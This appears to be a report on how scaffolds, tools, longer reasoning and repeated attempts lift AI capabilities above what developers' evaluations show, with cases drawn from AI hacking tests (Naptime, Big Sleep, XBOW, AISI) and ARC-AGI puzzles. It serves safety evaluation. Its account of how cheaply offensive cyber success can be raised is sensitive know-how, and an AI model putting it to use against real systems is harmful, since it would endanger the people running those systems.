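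Davidson and colleagues' second estimate for chain of thought suggests that the bias can be large. The figure above 9 comes from PaLM, a family of Google models. On some maths tests, the version with 62 billion weights improved more from chain of thought than from being scaled up to 540 billion weights, about 9 times as many. But Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little data for its size, so it was weaker than a model that large could have been. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate on eight sets of questions, using newer models that were probably better trained. On seven of the sets, the gain was between 1.2 and 2. Those questions were mostly less mathematical, so both estimates could be right for the tasks they cover, but "above 9 on many benchmarks" is a poor guide to the gain from chain of thought in general.

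On the eighth set, chain of thought raised the score of the model with 175 billion weights by more than 10 points. Yet the calculation gave a gain of 0.05, which would mean that chain of thought made the model as bad as one trained with a twentieth of the compute. Davidson and colleagues call this figure meaningless. It arose because, without chain of thought, the model with 175 billion weights did worse than the one with 52 billion, so the fitted line sloped downwards.

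The opposite failure produces enormous estimates. Minerva is a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on cleaned scientific text. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a straight-line fit gives a compute-equivalent gain of 1,700 for the fine-tuning alone, and 1,200,000 if Minerva also answers each problem many times and submits the most common answer. On GSM8K, another maths test, the same combination gives a gain of 6. The MATH estimates are so large because making plain PaLM bigger barely improved its score, which made b in the formula 10^(Δ/b) very small and the exponent large. Davidson and colleagues describe some of these values as implausibly high. The direct comparison, in which a Minerva with 8 billion weights beat a plain PaLM with 540 billion, supports only a gain above 67.

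So a high compute-equivalent gain can mean that the technique is very good or that extra training does little to improve performance on the task. The difference matters for an inability claim, because an evaluator wants to know whether the model will cross a threshold. If performance barely rises with training compute, a gain of a few points may be unimportant for that question even if it equals the effect of a thousandfold increase in compute.

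The measure cannot be applied to many scaffolds. A plain language model cannot run code or browse the web, however much compute went into its training, so there is no C′ to estimate. Davidson and colleagues give no compute-equivalent gain for Voyager, or for an agent that planned chemical syntheses and operated laboratory equipment. Claims that a model cannot hack or replicate autonomously depend heavily on techniques of this sort, so the measure is unavailable where a developer would most want it. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing scaffolds with each other instead, but little data was available for that in 2023.

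Gains also change with the size of the model, as they did with chain of thought, so a gain measured on a small model may understate what a larger one would get. This variation also makes the measure ambiguous. The extra compute that a plain model needs to match one using the technique is no longer the same as the compute that a developer could save by using the technique and keeping performance the same. Davidson and colleagues measured the extra compute and avoided projecting their estimates to larger models.

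Finally, the survey does not estimate how gains combine. If they multiplied, a few techniques would give absurdly large totals, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when several techniques help with the same task. One of their sources offers some evidence, though only from one sequence of additions on one kind of task. DeepMind added six techniques in turn to AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming. With 1,000 candidate programs per problem, a model with about a billion weights went from solving 6.7% of problems to solving 12.2%. Two of the techniques account for the whole net increase, and the effects of the other four roughly cancelled out.

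### SaferAI's forecast

In March 2024, Lifland and colleagues tried to turn these estimates into a rate of improvement. Working with SaferAI, an organisation that assesses risks from AI, they wanted to know how much more capable a model becomes after its weights are published or stolen. They intended their write-up as background for later experiments and published it early to get comments.

They first converted each gain into a gain on an "average task". For example, a web browser seemed to give a gain of 20 on answering questions but less on other tasks, so they multiplied 20 by two-fifths to get 8. They then combined the techniques within each type, using an exponent between 0 and 1 to represent how well a new technique adds to the older ones. In prompting, solved examples had a gain of 26 and chain of thought a gain of about 3, so with an exponent of 0.5 the total is 26 × 3^0.5, or about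 45. By October 2023, the totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools.

To combine the five types, they ranked the totals from largest to smallest and raised each to a smaller power than the one before:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

They set M, the composability constant, at 0.6. A value of 1 would mean that the gains from each type multiply in full, and 0 would mean that only the best type counts. With M at 0.6, the fitted trend implies that the techniques available each year are worth ten times as much training compute as those of the year before.

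The choice of M largely determines the answer. The yearly rates in the table are from Lifland and colleagues, and the totals come from putting their October 2023 figures into the formula.

| Composability constant M | Total gain by October 2023 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 1,200 | About 4-fold |
| 0.45 | About 5,700 | About 6-fold |
| 0.6 | About 45,000 | 10-fold |
| 0.8 | About 2.4 million | About 40-fold |

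All four values seemed defensible to them, though the total changes by a factor of about 2,000 between the first and the last. They chose 0.6 because it looked roughly right after they weighed a few considerations and tried some combinations. Their best evidence came from only one test, which requires combining facts from several documents. On that test, combining LATS with an older agent method helped about as much as full multiplication would predict. This supports a high M, but they thought the test might be unusually well suited to scaffolds.

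They write that "we do not want readers to take this number too seriously", and they give good reasons. Many of the inputs are guesses, and the "average task" is not well defined. Newer techniques also tend to use more compute per run, so part of the trend is higher spending rather than better methods. In the terms used earlier, the trend mixes outspending with later addition. They meant to exclude techniques that make a model more than 100 times as expensive to run, yet the list includes a verifier at 200 times and LATS at about 160. In the other direction, they left out techniques whose gain they could not express in compute. They expected these errors to roughly cancel but had no measurement to show it.

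More seriously, the trend does not follow any one model. Researchers tested each technique on the models they had at the time, but finding out how much a leaked model could improve requires applying each year's new techniques to the same weights. Returns might diminish much faster when the model stays the same, and Lifland and colleagues doubt that any technique could make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as good at competitive programming as GPT-4. They proposed experiments that try many combinations of techniques on a fixed model. They also recommended that future work mostly track raw scores instead of converting them into compute, because they had come to think the conversion could be misleading.

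### Estimates since 2023

Later work quotes a different yearly rate, from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's capability thresholds. The policy gives an informal estimate that techniques applied after pre-training improve efficiency threefold each year, but no reasoning for the number. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) repeats the estimate, with the warning that nearly all the techniques behind such estimates date from 2022 and 2023. The estimate is close to the lowest of SaferAI's rates, but both are loosely supported guesses, so their closeness adds little support to either.

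The main new estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In August 2025, its *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to models that developers train to reason before answering. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI models without reasoning training against their training compute. It used the curve to estimate how much compute such a model would need to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On a set of hard science questions, it would need about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o, the model that o1 was probably built on. Across several models and benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10.

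This estimate has some advantages over the 2023 ones. It fits a curve to several models from one family. Epoch AI also checked how widely reasoning helped, and found that only about 10% of the benchmarks it looked at showed essentially no improvement. But Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was based on, and most of the benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, the kind of task where reasoning training works best. The developers also did the reasoning training before release, so the estimate compares two products and does not measure what users added to one.

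Part of the gain comes from how long the model thinks, which users can often change. Thinking at length made the output of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, 10 to 20 times longer, and Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the compute-equivalent gain to the longer thinking and half to the training. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* attributes a larger share to longer thinking, at 63%, 82% and 92% on three benchmarks. Epoch AI's calculation divides up factors of compute and the paper's divides up percentage points, so part of the disagreement may come from converting between the two.

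Other researchers have improved the measure, but they studied pre-training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single number with a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. This removes the ambiguity in the 2023 definition by letting the gain vary with scale. In one comparison, the gain from using a modern transformer (the design behind current language models) instead of an older design was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If techniques applied after training behave similarly, a gain measured on a small model could be several times too low for a large one. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper projects from there to 10²³.

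Controlled experiments of the kind Davidson and colleagues wanted are also possible. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes one that added improvements to a small version of GPT-2, with about 165 million weights, and measured how much compute each improvement saved. These improvements were again changes to the original training, and a model that small would show little benefit from chain of thought.

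None of this replaces the 2023 survey. Epoch AI's 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, lists only three estimates of progress after pre-training: the survey, Anthropic's informal threefold rate and Epoch's own figure for reasoning models. It concludes that developers publish too little about the compute they use at this stage to establish a reliable trend.

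## Scaffolds and tools built by outsiders

Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing scaffolds, which works best when the model stays the same. In 2024, security researchers at Google ran a hacking test from Meta on a model that Meta had already tested, and got much higher scores. In the winter of 2025–26, an independent researcher combined several released models into a system that did far better on a set of visual puzzles than any of them had alone.

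### Meta's test

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) described a new set of security tests from Meta. Some of the tests used automatically generated programs of about 100 lines, each containing a security flaw. The model had to supply an input that exploited the flaw. It scored 1.0 for full success and less for partial success.

Most models failed to fully solve the tasks, though models that were better at coding scored higher. Bhatt and colleagues took this to mean that models could not yet write exploits on their own, but that the ability might grow with general coding skill. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown software flaws, quote the Meta paper's broader conclusion that the models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

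Glazunov and Brand thought Meta's version of the tasks was unrealistically hard. Meta's prompt contained the whole program and required an answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. This ruled out chain-of-thought prompting, a well-known way of getting better answers that had been public for more than two years by then. The model also could not run the program or correct an answer that was nearly right.

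### Project Naptime

In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand published results from Project Naptime, a scaffold that Project Zero had been developing since mid-2023. The scaffold let the model reason at length and gave it four tools. The model could look up parts of the program with a code browser, do exact calculations with a Python interpreter, use a debugger to see what the program did with a given input, and submit a claimed success for automatic checking with the fourth tool.

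Naptime's tools gave the model facts it would otherwise have had to guess. Some of the tasks depend on the exact length of an input, and language models are unreliable at counting. With the tools, the model could calculate the length, try it, see the result and adjust. The automatic check also let the system make many independent attempts and recognise one that worked.

The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the space set aside for its data. The memory corruption tasks cover a wider range of such errors, and the figures for them come from a corrected version of the test.

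| Test | Scaffold | One attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow | Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | Meta's prompt | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Memory corruption | Naptime | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tasks, most of the gain came from the scaffold, which added 69 points on a single attempt. Another 19 attempts with Meta's prompt added only 18 points, all from partial solutions. Google announced an improvement of up to 20 times, comparing Meta's published score of 0.05 for one attempt with the 1.00 that Naptime reached in ten or fewer attempts.

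The results were different on the memory corruption tasks, where the scaffold alone added 6 points and the extra attempts alone added 6, but the two together added 29. With Meta's prompt, the score stopped rising after ten attempts. In Naptime it kept rising, probably because each attempt could pursue and test a different idea. So 17 of the 29 points came only from combining the two changes, and an evaluator who tried each change separately would have missed them.

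Some of the improvement on these tasks came from better measurement. Glazunov and Brand added a standard tool that makes memory errors show up reliably as crashes. On a single attempt, this raised GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt from 0.12 to 0.26, a larger gain than the scaffold added. They also found that some programs contained an easy, unintended way to cause a crash. Removing it lowered Naptime's best GPT-4 Turbo score from 0.76 to 0.55, although the announcement still leads with 0.76.

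Naptime gave models both tools and room to reason, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Weaker models gained less. After 20 attempts at the buffer overflow tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 in Naptime. Glazunov and Brand think that smaller models struggle to chain so many tool calls together. Wording also mattered. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, went from 0.26 to as high as 0.72 when they added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

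Most of this gain was missed capability. The researchers published two months after Meta, using a model from November 2023 and methods that others had described by then. Meta's scores were therefore a poor guide to what GPT-4 Turbo could do on these tasks.

Meta's broader conclusion held up better. Glazunov and Brand also thought the tools needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work. Every test program contains a flaw that the model always reaches in the same way, whereas much of the work in real software is deciding where to look.

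### Big Sleep

Google DeepMind and Project Zero built Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, which searched real software for flaws. It had found its first real flaw by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*. The flaw was in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it before it reached a release. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* notes that the system used Gemini 1.5 Pro and that models are well suited to finding variants of already reported flaws. Starting from a known flaw also helps show where to look.

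Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the models in the Naptime tests five months earlier, so this find is close to a post-release gain in the strict sense, though Google may have updated the model in between. The result was still modest. ITPro quotes the team as calling the work "highly experimental". The team thought a fuzzer, which tests a program by feeding it malformed inputs, would do at least as well if tailored to the target, although their own attempt to find this flaw by fuzzing had failed.

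The later results are more impressive but are weaker evidence about any single model. In July 2025, Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep had helped identify another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were about to use. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped such an attack. The agent had help. Techzine reports that Google's analysts had already seen signs of preparations for an attack but could not find the cause. The next month, Google said Big Sleep had found 20 flaws in open-source programs. In Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities*, a spokesperson said the agent found and reproduced each flaw without human help, and an expert checked the findings before Google reported them.

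In a July 2026 post, Google credited Big Sleep with finding flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and graphics code during 2025. The Chrome team has since built another scaffold around Gemini. This system found a flaw that had been in the code for over 13 years. Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how the system combines several models, gives them records of past flaws and repeats its scans because the output varies between runs.

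Two Chrome releases in 2026 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined, but the AI system did not find all of them. By March, Google had also received more outside bug reports than in all of 2025. No one held the model fixed between Naptime and the new system, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better scaffolds and how much from better models. Most of the models are Google's own, so Google is an outsider only in the tests of OpenAI's models.

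### Land's system for ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two guesses. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, keeps some puzzles private and uses them to check submitted systems.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that one person built with AI help. It collects up to 29 candidate answers for each test grid: 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Google's Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. Some runs receive the puzzle as text, some as a picture, and others write a program to transform the grid. Three further runs of GPT-5.2 then read all the reasoning together and choose the two final guesses.

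ARC Prize announced the official result in February 2026. The table gives the scores on its private puzzles at that time.

| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in a scaffold by Poetiq, another outside developer | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |

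Land reports that the system beat the best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, by 18.7 points. But the system did not use GPT-5.2 Pro, so the fairer baseline is plain GPT-5.2, which generated most of the candidates and did all of the judging. The system scored 20 points higher than plain GPT-5.2 at about 20 times the cost. Land also describes the 54.0% as the score of Gemini 3 Pro on its own, but the paper's table lists it as the score of Poetiq's scaffold.

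The cost is probably inflated, because many requests to OpenAI's servers failed and Land's system had to repeat them. On the public puzzles, the system scored 76.1% at $19.69 per task. In the official run, a privacy setting also stopped the models from testing and revising their code, which may have lowered the score.

The paper's results give a rough estimate of which parts helped. At least one candidate answer was right for 144 of the 167 test grids in the public set, and the system submitted a correct answer for 128. Choosing the two most common answers would have solved 120, so the judges added only eight. Land did not run a version with only one model or one format, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from variety and how much from the number of attempts.

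Each score comes from a single run. With 120 private puzzles, sampling error alone is about 8 points either way. That is too small to explain a 20-point lead, but it makes the lead's exact size uncertain.

Land developed the design on earlier models in the autumn of 2025 before switching to GPT-5.2, so very little of it was added later. OpenAI could not have copied an unpublished system, but it could have generated many answers and used a model to choose among them, as researchers had done for years. The rest of the gain came from spending an extra $37 per puzzle.

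### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to discover the goal and the rules by acting, and their score depends on how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of scores for OpenAI's model, using two harnesses, or scaffolds. The costs are for the whole private set, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

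| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so earlier work remains available. This made more difference than the reasoning setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

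ARC Prize published both scores in September 2026, on the day OpenAI began releasing Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the outside tester's scaffold and 99.9% with features that the developer had designed. The gap shows how much a score can depend on the scaffold when the weights and the date are the same. It is not a post-release gain, because nobody had yet had time to improve on the model.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons fairer, and because ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to succeed under those conditions. That is a sensible way to rank models. But a claim that a model can't do something should be judged against the best score users can get, and OpenAI's customers can use the adapter's features.

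OpenAI had raised the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as much output. OpenAI already used both settings in its own products, so the low score missed capability the model already had. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed the same effect.

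### XBOW's claim about GPT-5

XBOW sells an automated system that tests websites and other software for security flaws. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, August 2025) claimed that GPT-5 was far better at hacking inside XBOW's agent than OpenAI's tests had suggested. XBOW was describing its own product, and the numbers do not quite support the claim.

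OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that the main reasoning version of GPT-5 performed about as well as its predecessor, o3, on hacking puzzles and solved none of five simulated network attacks without help. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 was below its threshold for high cyber risk, but added that better scaffolds could raise the results substantially.

XBOW's main figure is a rise in its agent's score on an internal benchmark, from 55% with a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models to 79% with GPT-5. The agent also exploited flaws in nearly twice as many live targets in the same time with GPT-5. Both comparisons measure the benefit of changing the model while keeping the scaffold. To measure what the scaffold added, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 on the same tasks without it, and the company reports no such test.

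The results suggest that OpenAI's tests missed an improvement. De Moor and Ziegler had gained little from o3, and their best setup before GPT-5 was the combination of Sonnet and Gemini. GPT-5 looked much better than o3 in their agent but about the same in OpenAI's tests. The two sets of tasks differ, so the scaffold is only one possible reason for the discrepancy.

The system card itself contains better evidence. GPT-5's smaller "mini" version did better than the main version on the simulated attacks, and OpenAI thought this was probably because the main version tended to stop sooner. If so, the main version's results probably understate its ability. Pattern Labs, an outside security company now called Irregular, tested the main version with its own methods and found it better than o3. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Irregular still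 judged that it fell short of a dependable offensive tool. XBOW did not dispute OpenAI's own assessment, and XBOW's figures give no reason to think that GPT-5 had crossed the threshold.

### Whether better models need less scaffolding

These gains may shrink as models improve, because a good model should be able to plan, check its work and keep notes without an elaborate program around it. Land expects this to happen with the ARC-AGI-2 system. By the time the paper came out, new models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost.

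Some scaffolding has also become counterproductive. Land tried telling the models to identify objects, describe the rule and then apply it step by step. The more detailed the instructions were, the worse the system did on the hardest puzzles, and the final prompt includes very little guidance on how to think. These were informal trials during development, but they fit the plausible explanation that developers now train models to do what users once had to request in the prompt.

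This supports the idea that a newer model needs less help to match an older one. But the newer model might still gain just as much, or more, from a good scaffold, and that gain is what matters for a claim that the newer model is unable to do something. The recent evidence on this gain is mixed. In XBOW's agent, early reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones and GPT-5 did much better, so the scaffold's value did not simply fall as models improved.

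The closest comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, where similar changes to memory helped two successive OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 25 points and the stronger GPT-6 Astra gained 37, although Sol was tested on the public games and Astra on the private ones. Sol's score nearly tripled while Astra's rose 1.6-fold, but Astra started at 62.7%, so its score could not have tripled. More reasoning made up for part of the poor memory, as Astra's scores with the two harnesses differed by 80 points at low reasoning effort and 36 at maximum. Two models, one of them scoring close to 100%, are not enough to tell whether the benefit is shrinking.

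Companies that use the models still build scaffolds around them. XBOW (2026) called GPT-5.5 a significant advance in offensive security but said that real work also needs a system to preserve context, coordinate agents and check findings. XBOW sells such a system, so its opinion is weak evidence by itself. Google's work on Chrome is somewhat better evidence, because Google has access to strong models and still found it worthwhile to add past records, repeated scans and a separate reviewing agent.

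Models are also starting to build some of the tools themselves. In a further test, ARC Prize gave Astra a protected environment where it could run code. Astra wrote programs to read the board, search for moves and keep notes, and for one maze game it added separate programs to handle combat and track patrols. People may have less to write by hand, but the scaffold still has to let the model run code and save files. An evaluator who withholds those permissions will miss the tools the model would have built with them.

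## Larger token budgets and repeated attempts

Part of the gain in Land's ARC-AGI-2 system came from spending more on each puzzle. Anyone with access to a model can do the same without writing a new scaffold, by letting one attempt run longer or by making many attempts and keeping one that works. Neither approach changes the weights or takes much skill, so a test with a small budget can miss capabilities that an ordinary user with a little money would find.

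### The chance of at least one success

Evaluators describe repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 3%. An evaluator who makes 20 attempts then has a 54% chance of seeing only failures and concluding that the model can't do the task, while someone who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

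In practice, p is unknown. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate pass@k with a formula from Chen and colleagues (2021). They run n attempts at a task, count the c attempts that succeed, and calculate

1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k),

where (n choose k) is the number of different groups of k that n attempts contain. The fraction is the share of those groups in which every attempt failed. With 20 attempts, 2 successes and k = 5, there are 15,504 possible groups of five, and 8,568 of them contain no success. The estimate is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 44.7%.

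Substituting 2/20 for p in the first formula gives 41.0%. This shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average, because the curve (1 − p)ᵏ bends upwards, so underestimating p raises the predicted failure rate more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it. The better formula works only for k up to n, so 20 attempts cannot give a figure for pass@100. It also returns zero whenever c is zero, even if the next attempt would have succeeded.

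The value of p differs between tasks in a benchmark. If a model solves half of the tasks 50% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time, its average success rate is about 25%. Applying the formula to that average gives a pass@10 of 94%, but the true figure is about 50%, because in ten attempts the model solves nearly all of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones. Evaluators therefore have to apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results.

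*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses these differences to explain a pattern in real results. On any single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. The average of that chance across a benchmark shrinks much more slowly if there are enough problems that the model rarely solves. Success rates varied in the same way across 159 harmful requests that researchers used to test the safeguards of frontier models. A benchmark average may therefore rise slowly while a persistent user quickly succeeds at the task they care about.

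The formula also assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the next one's chance of success. This is roughly true in a laboratory, where evaluators can reset the target each time. On a live network, a failure may alert the defenders or permanently close the route of attack. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* raises this problem for attacks on well-guarded targets. However, an attacker who keeps notes on what failed may do better than the formula predicts, because the formula treats attempts as independent.

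### Recognising a correct answer

Repeated attempts are much less useful if nobody can tell which one succeeded. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues showed this with models that are now old. They had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, fix bugs in real software, where automatic tests could check each fix. It solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

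Several attempts with a weaker model could also cost less than one attempt with a better model. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the set for $10.80 in total. One attempt per problem solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three models ran in the same scaffold.

Maths word problems gave a different result, because no tool could check the answers automatically. With a small Llama model, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But a system has to choose one answer to submit. The researchers tried taking the most common answer, which misses a right answer that turns up only once in a thousand attempts, and using a second model to score the candidates. Over the same range, the best of these methods raised the share of problems answered correctly only from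 40.5% to 41.4%.

Checkers can also be faulty. In the software benchmark, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same repair. In a set of programming puzzles, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected some correct solutions. With more attempts, a checker is also more likely to accept a wrong answer. If it passes 1% of wrong answers, it has a 92% chance of passing at least one out of 250.

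Results at very large values of k therefore deserve some suspicion. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% on competition maths to 57% with 10,000 attempts, but the scoring checked only the final answer, and 10,000 guesses will hit some answers by luck. The researchers read 105 worked solutions with correct answers and found over 90% of them sound, but those came from a better model on an easier test, so they don't establish whether Pythia's solutions were sound. On the programming puzzles, every Pythia model still scored zero after 10,000 attempts, although whether such a zero reflects a limit set by the weights is a separate question.

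In hacking, an attacker can often find out whether an exploit works by trying it on the target. A thousand candidate answers would be much less help in chemistry, where someone has to do a laboratory experiment to find out whether a model's instructions work.

### What one success costs

Irregular points out that even a 1% success rate can matter, because many attackers need to succeed only once and can try again cheaply. It proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. One of its examples is a challenge in which a program uses encryption incorrectly. A leading model solved it in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 each, or about $224 per success. On a harder challenge, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of attempts. These ran for longer and cost $40.18 each,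 or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat tasks with such manageable costs as practically solved.

An attacker might need more attempts than the average. To have a 95% chance of solving the encryption challenge, they would have to budget for 175 attempts, or about $670.

Irregular intends the measure mainly for attackers who go after many weakly guarded systems and lose little when they fail. A state trying to break into one well-guarded network unnoticed cares more about succeeding within a few attempts. Prices fall over time, so Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside costs. Irregular also wants evaluators to report how much they spent on each task the model never solved, because giving up after $2 is much weaker evidence that the model can't solve it than giving up after $10,000.

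### Fifty million tokens per attempt

In March 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study with Irregular on what happens when a single attempt can run for much longer. Each organisation raised the usual limits on some of its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps of the scaffold's loop. Software condensed the earlier history of each attempt to fit in the model's context window. The models included some released in November 2025 and older ones.

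According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also improved but made less use of the extra tokens. Recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field.

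These long attempts were cheap. With the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per attempt ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for most hard ones, and approached $100 for a few. Evaluation is expensive because it takes many tasks and several attempts at each, but an attacker pays only for attempts on the target they want. A large AI developer can easily spend $10 an attempt, so this gain is closer to a capability that the developer's testing missed than to one that an attacker gets by outspending the developer.

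AISI and Irregular also measured how the cost per success changes with the token budget. With a very small budget, hardly any attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI suggests finding the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid wasting money. That makes sense for a general estimate but not for a claim that a model can't do something, because an evaluator who stops at that budget may miss successes on the tasks that take longest.

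The study's samples were big enough to show that more tokens helped, but too small to give precise success rates. AISI also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold.

AISI normally uses a much smaller cap, 2.5 million tokens, when it tracks progress over time, because a fixed cap makes old and new models comparable. It converts the results into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the best models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

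The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the set takes a human about 12 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that without the small token cap, success rates are too high to calculate horizons. The same post reports that under the cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

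### Extending the curve

To show why small budgets matter, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over 4.64 doublings of the budget, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend held for another 3.32 doublings, to 500 million tokens, the success rate would be 30 + 3.32 × 5.4, or about 48%.

There are good reasons to doubt that it would hold. The straight line reaches 0% at about 1 million tokens and 100% at about 400 billion, so it cannot be right everywhere, and the real trend could bend well before the upper end. The model may lack some fact or skill that the remaining tasks require, and more time will not necessarily supply it. In a long attempt, the model may also commit early to a wrong approach, or lose an important detail when the software condenses its history. AISI's tests of these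 tasks in March stopped at 50 million tokens, so they provide little evidence about budgets up to ten times larger.

An attacker could instead split the 500 million tokens into ten fresh attempts of 50 million each. If the model has a 30% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it will solve about 97% of them within ten attempts. If it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, ten attempts will still solve only 30%. The average success rate on a single attempt is 30% in both cases, so nobody can work out what repeated attempts would add unless evaluators publish results for each task.

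### Seven benchmarks

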